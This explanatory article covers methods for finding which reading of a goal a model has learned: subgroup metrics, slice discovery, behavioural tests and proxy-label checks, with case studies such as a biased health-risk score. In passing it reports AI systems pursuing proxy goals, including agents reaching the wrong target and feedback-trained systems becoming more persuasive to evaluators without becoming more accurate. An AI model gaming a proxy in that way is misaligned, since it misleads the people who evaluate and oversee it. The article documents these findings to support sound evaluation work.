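# How to find out which reading of a goal a model has learned: subgroup metrics, slice discovery, behavioural tests and counterfactual inputs

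## Why an average score cannot show which reading of a goal a model learned

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People usually state its goal loosely ("sort the photographs by animal", "remove abusive comments"), so more than one precise rule can fit the goal. Each of these rules is a reading of the goal. Two readings may require the same output on almost every input. The inputs on which they require different outputs are the disputed inputs.

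A much-cited example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" required the same moves. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, trained agents could miss it and run competently to the end. The training levels contained no disputed inputs, so no score on them could have shown which reading the agents had learned.

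### From a stated goal to a training signal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish three objectives, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they use to build the system, such as a reward, a set of labels or a scoring formula. The revealed objective is the goal that best describes what the system does.

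The design objective can fail to match the ideal one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. In the experiment it gives as an example, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the human evaluators but were right no more often than before. The evaluators' approval was a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for the one actually wanted. The revealed objective can also fail to match the design objective, which is usually called goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun is an example of this, because the reward was for the coin throughout.

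Shah and colleagues hold that the revealed objective depends on the setting and that several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, a CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fits both readings. Their account does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, so "the reading a model learned" describes what the model does across inputs, including those it has not yet received.

Designers seldom choose between readings deliberately, but their practical decisions about data and scoring partly determine the choice.

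The most obvious place where a team picks a reading is the label. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object breaks a rule. Someone might agree that a comment contains a swear word but deny that it breaks a forum's rule against abuse. A team that collects the factual labels and then uses the model to enforce the rule has picked a reading. The makers of a well-known health-care algorithm did something similar when they predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care.

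The weighting of errors is easier to overlook. Suppose a filter estimates that a comment is abusive with probability p. If letting abuse through is as bad as deleting a harmless comment, the filter should delete when p is above 0.5. If letting abuse through is nine times as bad, it should delete when 9p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 0.1. A team that never discusses the weighting will often get equal weights by default, and its filter will then leave up many comments that might be abusive, deleting only those that probably are.

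Weighting also makes it hard to tell where a reading came from. OpenAI tuned its language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but Shah and colleagues note that it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They speculate that the tuning included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the labellers therefore preferred the informative answer, the model learned the goal that the labels reflected, and the fault lay in the design objective. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

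Sampling also matters, because it determines how often the learner meets a disputed input. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small mazes where an intended goal (reach the cheese) and a proxy goal (reach the top left corner) usually coincided. They varied the proportion of "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing the proxy goal loses reward. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents kept to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The same held in a game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. An earlier CoinRun experiment that they cite needed no more than 2%. There is evidently no general threshold, so including a few contrary examples in the training data does not guarantee that the model has learned from them.

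### Data that fit several rules

Even when the labels, weights and sample are fixed, more than one rule may fit the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that the developers set aside for testing). If the pipeline uses only held-out performance to choose among these predictors, its choice is arbitrary.

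The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Infected people transmit the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives the same early curve as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. At the peak, though, about 30% of the population is infectious with the ten-day illness and less than 5% with the two-day illness. In their simulations, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined which peak was predicted.

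Image classifiers have the same problem. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both score perfectly on these photographs. Which rule a classifier learns depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some rules over others that comes with its architecture and training method. It also depends on chance, since training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, which shows that an agent may learn to pursue the wrong goal if more than one goal fits the training environment. The lemma does not show how likely this is.

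Instructions can leave a language model's goal underspecified, just as training can. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of asking the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluating an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and on such expressions "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering" lead to the same behaviour. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6.

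Running a model several times on the same task may not reveal that the task is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* with three coding models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models repeatedly returned the largest number, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number. Other researchers had deliberately made versions of a set of short Python exercises ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On between 23% and 55% of these altered tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly one in ten tasks with the original wording. The count includes tasks that a model could not do, and artificial flaws may not resemble natural ones, but the rise shows that a model can settle on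 one wrong reading and follow it consistently.

### The arithmetic of disputed inputs

Let q be the share of inputs on which two readings of the goal give different answers. A model that follows the wrong reading perfectly is right on all the other inputs, so its average accuracy is only q below perfect.

A hypothetical test set contains 10,000 photographs of cows and camels. Reading A labels each photograph by its animal, and reading B labels it by its background. The readings agree on 96% of the photographs, so q, the share on which they disagree, is 4%. The scoring outcome, which is the label the evaluator marks each answer against, follows reading A. One model follows B exactly. Another follows A but makes random errors on 4% of each kind of photograph.

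| Scored by reading A | Background model (follows B exactly) | Animal model (follows A, 4% random errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 agreed photographs | 9,600 right (100%) | 9,216 right (96%) |
| 400 disputed photographs | 0 right (0%) | 384 right (96%) |
| All 10,000 photographs | 9,600 right (96%) | 9,600 right (96%) |

The averages are identical, and ten times as many photographs would only measure the same 96% more precisely. The reason is plain once the average is written out. If a is the error rate on agreed inputs and d the error rate on disputed inputs, then

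overall error = (1 − q) × a + q × d.

The evaluator knows the overall error and wants d, the error on disputed inputs, but doesn't know a, the error on the rest. If disputed inputs make up 4% of the total (q = 4%), an overall error of 4% is compatible with a = 0 and d = 100%, with both at 4%, or with d = 0 and a slightly above 4%. Scoring the disputed inputs separately measures d directly, and very few are needed to tell the two models apart. On 20 disputed photographs, the background model gets none right and the animal model gets about 19.

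Between two equally skilled models, the one with the right reading should have the better average, but the difference is often too small to detect. Suppose there are two possible outputs, both models make random errors on 4% of cases, and q is 0.5%. The model with the wrong reading then has an overall error of 4.46% instead of 4%. On a test of 2,000 cases, the standard error of each score, its typical chance variation, is about 0.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. Even an evaluator who sees a gap of half a point cannot tell from the averages whether a different reading caused it.

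The same arithmetic applies during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider goals scaled so that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels. Real training stops short of the optimum, and if that share is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, an agent with the wrong goal counts as a success. The theorem proves only that such an agent is among the acceptable results, but the maze experiments suggest that training often finds one.

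How much the wrong reading matters depends on the inputs the model receives after release. If disputed photographs rise from 4% to half of all inputs, the background model's accuracy falls from 96% to 50%, while the animal model's does not change.

### Looking at the disputed inputs

To find out which reading a model learned, an evaluator has to find inputs for which the readings imply different outputs and check what the model does there. Lee and colleagues' method trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree on new, unlabelled data, then selects the inputs where they disagree most for labelling. In their cow and camel illustration, one labelled cow in the desert is enough to show whether the labels refer to the animal or the background. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the training labels completely, their method with four labels from the new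 data did better than two other methods with 128. These methods also differ in other ways, so the choice of inputs may not account for all of the difference.

Evaluators have four main kinds of method for finding out which reading a model has learned, and each requires them to supply different things beforehand. Group metrics report performance separately for subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as age or dialect, so they require those attributes for every case and a scoring outcome. Slice discovery methods search for coherent parts of the data on which the model does badly. They can work without recorded attributes, but they require a scoring outcome and a numerical representation that places similar inputs near each other. Behavioural tests are small sets of inputs, each with a stated expectation about the output, so someone must be able to say what the model ought to do and write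 the inputs. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. To use such pairs, evaluators must choose a feature, have a way to change it without changing the rest, and decide whether the output should change too.

All of these methods can show which reading a model learned, but deciding which reading is right takes knowledge from outside the dataset. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) observe in *Predicting is not Understanding* that an animal classifier should rely on shape and ignore background texture, whereas for traffic signs or medical images it can be sensible to put colour or texture first.

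The scores in the table also depend on which reading the evaluator uses to mark the answers. If the evaluator marks the same 10,000 photographs by reading B, the background model gets 100%. The animal model gets about 92%, because correctly identifying cows on sand and camels on grass now counts as a mistake.

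## Writing down the rival readings and choosing the outcome to score against

An evaluator has to write the rival readings down before measuring anything. The work has four steps:

1. List the readings, each as a rule definite enough that two people applying it to the same input would give the same answer.
2. Find a measurable outcome for each reading.
3. Use these outcomes to locate the disputed inputs.
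4. Score the same model against every outcome, both on all inputs and on the disputed inputs alone.

The model stays fixed throughout, because retraining it for each outcome would show what other models are possible, but not which reading the existing one has learned.

The goal "find the patients who need extra care" could mean finding those who will cost the most next year, those with the most chronic illnesses, or those whose emergencies better care could prevent. Insurance claims record costs, medical records list diagnoses, and hospitals count emergency visits. If a programme has room for 3% of patients, a patient is a disputed input when they are in the top 3% on one outcome but not on another. Most patients are not disputed, because very ill people usually cost a lot and healthy people little.

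### A health-risk score marked by cost and by illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

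In the health system studied, the algorithm produced a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White between 2013 and 2015, and contained about 100,000 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient observed for one year.

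The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, and Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, a difference of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%.

The same scores looked very different when checked against illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than White patients, who had 3.8. A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, and found that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

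To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of patients automatically identified for the programme who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

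The two outcomes diverged because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

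A more accurate forecast of cost would not have removed the problem. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,600 in another. A perfectly accurate forecast of $8,000 then means four conditions for someone in the first group and five for someone in the second.

An evaluator who had split the results by race and compared predicted with actual spending would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. Comparing predictions with the training label in each group can show that a model predicts the label less accurately for some people, but the evaluator needs a second outcome to detect that the label itself stands for something different in each group.

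### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, changing only the label. They trained them on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
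|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group and reduced the share of spending that the group accounted for. The switch would therefore be worse for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients, but not for one that wants to find ill patients. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) supports this with a formal test that uses chronic illness as the outcome. The test rejected the hypothesis that reducing the algorithm's unequal effect on Black and white patients must make its predictions less accurate.

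The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the rest of the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

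Doctors' judgement might have corrected the original score, but it made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

An overall average can mislead even when the outcome is better chosen. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using artificial records that the original researchers had generated to resemble the real ones. The average prediction (1.35 conditions) nearly matched the average outcome (1.36). But the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few for a group with hypertension and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the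 patient-years, and too many for healthier patients. These errors cancelled out in the average. Black patients were more likely than White patients to be in the group with hypertension (49% against 33%), and a racial gap remained within that group.

Modenesi and colleagues also compared two models of the same type that differed only in their training label. The model trained on cost made errors in the same places as the commercial score. For the model trained on health, they could rule out an average error of more than a quarter of a condition in any of the five main groups. This is good evidence that the label caused the difference, although artificial records cannot give exact figures for real patients.

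### Working with a proxy

Sometimes a team cannot switch to a better label because nobody has recorded one. The choice of predictors then matters more than usual.

Developers often give a model every predictor they have and expect it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give an example of how this can fail. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on whether people commit crimes, that person has probably committed fewer, because crimes there are more likely to lead to arrest. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

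They also derive a formula for the effect of an extra predictor, assuming that each model predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. Let V be the additional variance in the proxy that the new predictor explains. Let C be the average covariance between the larger model's prediction and the true outcome, among people who are alike on the other predictors. Adding the predictor then changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

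V − 2C.

V is positive if the predictor improves predictions of the proxy at all. The error on the true outcome therefore rises if C is negative, as in the policing example, or positive but less than half of V. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, C equals V and the extra predictor helps. A team can estimate V from its data, but estimating C requires either measurements of the true outcome or assumptions about it.

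Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the artificial health records too. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic information. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of these patients than the larger one and also selected more Black patients. A team without a health label could have gained something by removing predictors, if it had suspected that cost was a distorted measure of need.

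Another option is to keep the predictor but model how the proxy arises. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) illustrates this with diabetes, which many people have without a diagnosis. Insurance affects access to care and therefore who gets diagnosed. In an ordinary regression trained on diagnoses, adding insurance status made predictions of actual diabetes worse. A model in which the threshold for diagnosis depended on insurance predicted diabetes better than ordinary regressions. However, building such a model requires outside knowledge about how insurance affects diagnosis.

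A team may also want to check a label for distortion before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called AEquity, which uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity tracks how the reconstruction error changes as the sample grows to estimate how many examples the network needs to learn each group's data. If the network needs many more examples for people with a given label in one group than in another, the label may apply to different sorts of people in each group.

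A test of AEquity on the health-care example used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the AEquity values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47. The scale is logarithmic, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When high risk was defined by chronic conditions instead, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

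This result is promising, but the sample was small, and the researchers already knew which label was distorted and had a better one to compare it with. Two groups may differ in how hard they are to learn because their illnesses differ, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause. A large difference is a reason to investigate a label, but a small one does not prove that the label measures what the team wants.

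### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure a construct, which is something they cannot observe directly, such as depression. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. One part of this is discriminant validity, which requires that the measure not capture some other construct instead. A depression questionnaire would lack discriminant validity if its scores predicted anxiety as accurately as they predicted depression.

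*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The evaluator first names one or more permissible proxies, which are acceptable stand-ins for the intended outcome, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. The impermissible proxy can be a personal characteristic, such as race, or an unwanted outcome, such as a different disease.

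Next, the evaluator calibrates the model's score separately for each outcome. They use part of the data to fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of that outcome. On the remaining data, they calculate a loss for each person and outcome. The loss is larger when the predicted probability of what happened is lower.

The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones. If there is one permissible proxy, the evaluator compares the model's losses on the two proxies for each person. If there are several, the evaluator ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest and averages the impermissible proxy's rank across people. With three permissible proxies, that average should be about 2.5 if the model predicts all four outcomes equally well. If it is clearly higher, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes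 that the model has discriminant validity with respect to that impermissible proxy. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small.

The version with several permissible proxies is more lenient than the null hypothesis suggests. If the impermissible proxy ranked third out of four for every person, its average rank would be 3 and the model would pass, even though it predicted the impermissible proxy better than one of the permissible outcomes.

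#### The admissions example

Coston applied the test to a model that used law-school applicants' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxies were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white.

The model passed the test of discriminant validity for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people, but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide information about race, also failed the test for race.

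Race could rank well even for a model that contained no information about it, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A forecast that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would use no information about individuals, yet its average logarithmic loss would be only about 0.25. The equivalent forecast for an outcome that half of people have, such as above-median grades, would have a loss of about 0.69. Calibration adjusts the forecasts to these frequencies, but it does not make the outcomes equally easy to predict.

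Separate evidence suggests that this was not the whole explanation for the original model. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with an outcome than to a random person without it, and it does not depend on how common the outcome is. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.65 for final grades and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the model separated people by race better than by any measure of success. The case against the second model is weaker, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than their correlations with the permissible outcomes. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking how much a model improves on a constant forecast for each outcome.

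#### Limits in the criminal-justice example

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Coston tested it on data from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. The test did not establish discriminant validity for either.

The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, was close to 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. With two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at most 0.025, so the result for race just missed the threshold. If Coston had tested race alone, the threshold would have been 0.05 and the score would have passed. An evaluator can therefore change the conclusion by adding or removing impermissible proxies after seeing the results, so they should settle the full list of proxies and models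 beforehand.

A clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police arrest some groups more often than others for similar behaviour. A model could predict re-arrest much better than race does and still predict reoffending poorly. The data also left out defendants who stayed in detention, although courts would use such a score for them too.

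The test can only rule out a reading that someone has named. In the health-care case, the score hardly separated Black from White patients (their average percentiles were 52 and 50), so testing for race, the obvious impermissible proxy, would not have revealed the problem. The reading that mattered was cost, which the manufacturer regarded as the right target. Someone would have had to question that choice before this test could find the problem.

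### Who should write the list

Statistical methods can't determine which readings belong on the list. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since the programmes partly aim to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to compare ten widely used algorithms. A hospital's finance department might still prefer that reading, while its doctors and patients might prefer one based on illness. Scores can show each group what the algorithm does under the reading they prefer, but not whose preference should count.

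People who will act on the model's output should contribute to the list of rival readings, because they know what decision they need to make. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One algorithm learned that asthma lowered the risk. The computer scientists learned from doctors that this was probably because asthma patients often went straight to intensive care and received aggressive treatment. The records of deaths were accurate, but the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without special treatment.

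People affected by the decisions may notice other readings. A patient who avoids appointments because of the travel, for example, knows something about medical spending that claims data do not record. Developers can then say which outcomes are available and what each would take to measure. Including readings that the team thinks are wrong makes sense, because the team can't test a reading it left out, and testing one more takes little work once the outcome exists. People often write goals for language models as instructions, and ambiguous wording makes the list of readings harder to complete.

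Whoever has authority over the programme should choose the intended reading and record the reasons before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise a team may be tempted to choose the outcome on which its model does best.

### When a reading has no outcome

Some readings have no direct measurement. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways in which a recorded proxy can differ from the outcome that decision-makers care about. The proxy may measure the outcome badly, or it may show what happened after the decision someone made but not what would have happened after a different one. Decisions can also push the proxy and the outcome in different directions. For example, a care programme might raise a patient's medical costs while improving their health.

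In the pneumonia case, for example, nobody can observe how patients with asthma who received intensive care would have fared with ordinary treatment. Checking their death records more carefully would not help, because the records only show what happened after intensive care. To estimate the missing outcome, researchers need comparable patients who received different treatment, or assumptions about what the treatment changed.

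If the outcome is measurable but expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group, which may be too small for training a model but large enough for comparing existing ones. For instance, a hospital could pay for full medical examinations of a few hundred patients. The examinations would be most informative for patients on whom the readings probably disagree, such as those with low past spending but signs of serious illness. The hospital should also examine some randomly chosen patients, in case its guess about where the readings disagree is wrong.

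Scoring against several imperfect outcomes can help if they have different faults. In the health-care study, both diagnoses and laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. That agreement is more convincing than either result alone, although both depend on patients seeing a doctor.

If nobody can collect the outcome, evaluators can simulate it under a range of assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony cases, for which they had records of later arrests but not of later crimes. They varied the assumed relationship between being arrested in a heavily policed area and committing another crime, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The model predicted crime better without location when they assumed a negative relationship, and better with it when they assumed a sufficiently strong positive one. The arrest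 data could not determine which assumption was right, so the simulation could not settle whether to include location.

If the answer changes across plausible assumptions, the evaluator should keep the reading on the list and mark it as untested. They may still be able to say what the model should do in a few specific cases, which is enough for a behavioural test even without a recorded outcome.

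## Measuring performance separately for named groups

Evaluators often cannot list every disputed input, but they may be able to find groups in which such inputs are common. A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each subgroup. Suppose the cow and camel photographs come in equal numbers from five countries. Cows on sand and camels on grass make up 16% of the photographs from one country and 1% of those from each of the others. A classifier that relies on the background is right 96% of the time overall, but 84% of the time in the first country and 99% in the other four. If every country had the same share of disputed photographs, the classifier would score 96% in all five, and evaluators would learn nothing from the breakdown. The choice of groups therefore limits which wrong readings an evaluation can detect.

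### Designing the evaluation

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the decisions evaluators must make, from the purpose of the evaluation to how much of it to publish. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible performance gaps and can change direction, while a confirmatory one tests hypotheses stated beforehand and has to account for everything else that could affect performance. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

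#### Which groups

Evaluators can define groups by social categories, such as race, or by observable properties, such as skin tone. They may care more about race because of existing injustices, but they need people to report their own race or someone else to guess it. Skin tone avoids some of these difficulties and may be closer to what an image classifier responds to, but results by skin tone support fewer conclusions about race.

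Performance can also differ across combinations of attributes. The 2018 Gender Shades study found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Evaluators may also fail to anticipate which attribute matters most. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups compare language models, and age divided their preferences more than any other attribute. The study measured people's preferences rather than the models' accuracy.

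#### Whose data

An evaluator can reuse an existing dataset, scrape a new one from the web, take records from the system's actual use, or collect data directly from people. Reuse is cheap, but the groups of interest may be nearly absent. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one existing face dataset and 4.4% in another, so it introduced a new dataset built from photographs of members of six parliaments. Records from actual use reflect real conditions but may not include group labels. Collecting data directly from people gives the evaluator the most control but costs the most.

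Data can also leave out the cases where a system fails. If evaluators test a face-identification system only on images where software has detected a face, they will miss any group whose faces the software often fails to detect. Language data can have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used segments of recorded conversation, but they point out that most evaluations of dialect bias have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text.

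Groups usually differ in more than the attribute of interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems failed to match images of Asian people more often than images of Black or white people, but noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups. Evaluators can hold such a factor constant, but this may hide a problem. Poor lighting, for example, harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good lighting would miss that gap. Barocas and colleagues recommend testing a range of values for the factor when the aim is to confirm whether a gap exists.

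#### Which comparison

If a model's false-negative rate is 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, the gap is 9 percentage points, or a tenfold difference. The same results reported as success rates are 99% and 90%, which look much closer.

The reference point also changes the size of a gap. If a group makes up a share w of the data, then

gap from the overall average = (1 − w) × gap from everyone else.

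A group that makes up half the data and does 10 points worse than everyone else is therefore only 5 points below the average.

### How the metric can favour a reading

Suppose a model estimates each person's risk of an illness as either 70% or 10%, and a clinic refers everyone whose estimate is 70% to a specialist. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
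|---|---|---|
| Referred (70% risk) | 70 ill, 30 healthy | 350 ill, 150 healthy |
| Not referred (10% risk) | 90 ill, 810 healthy | 50 ill, 450 healthy |
| Error rate | 12% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 56% | 12.5% |
| Calibration: share actually ill at each risk level | 70% and 10% | 70% and 10% |

The error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, is higher for group B. The false-negative rate, the share of ill people whom the clinic does not refer, is much higher for group A, where the model misses 90 of 160 ill people. Calibration, the match between stated risks and outcomes, is perfect for both groups. The results differ because 40% of group B is ill, compared with 16% of group A.

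Each metric fits a different reading of "refer the people who need a specialist". The model serves group B worse if the goal is to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and group A worse if the goal is to avoid missing ill people. If the goal is to give an estimate that means the same thing for everyone, there is no gap between the groups. All three metrics depend on the outcome used to score the model, which here is whether the person is really ill.

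The criminal-justice score COMPAS shows the same conflict in real data. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, analysed records of 6,781 people and counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, young African-American defendants received high-risk scores substantially more often than the average defendant. Yet among people with high-risk scores, African-American defendants were more likely to reoffend than Caucasian defendants, by at least 1.87 percentage points (with 90% confidence). Someone who mainly wants to avoid labelling harmless people as dangerous would choose the first comparison. The company behind COMPAS preferred the second, which measures how informative a high-risk score is.

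### How many cases a group needs

A model that answers 20 of 25 cases correctly has an observed accuracy of 80%, but its true accuracy could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty for small samples. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 25 cases with an observed accuracy of 80%, the Wilson interval runs from about 61% to 91%. For 2,500 cases with the same accuracy, it is 80% plus or minus about 1.6 points. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the observed accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For 25 correct answers out of 25, it has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

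Comparing two groups takes more data than many evaluators expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 1,100 cases in each group. Some metrics use only part of a group, so in a group of 25 people of whom 16% are ill, the false-negative rate would be calculated from four people.

Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine attributes. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 cases would contain fewer than ten per combination on average. Real groups are also uneven. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients split into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. The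 sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only 6 were both over 80 and Hispanic.

The number of cases can overstate how much information there is when many cases come from the same person. Herlihy and colleagues also examined the errors of five speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate effects. That evidence disappeared, and the intervals became much wider, when they averaged each speaker's results first.

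Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. *SONIC-O1* (2026), an evaluation of models that process audio and video, therefore set a minimum size for a meaningful effect, in addition to requiring at least 100 cases per group. On one of its tasks, most differences by race were statistically significant but below the minimum effect size.

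### Using related groups to estimate small ones

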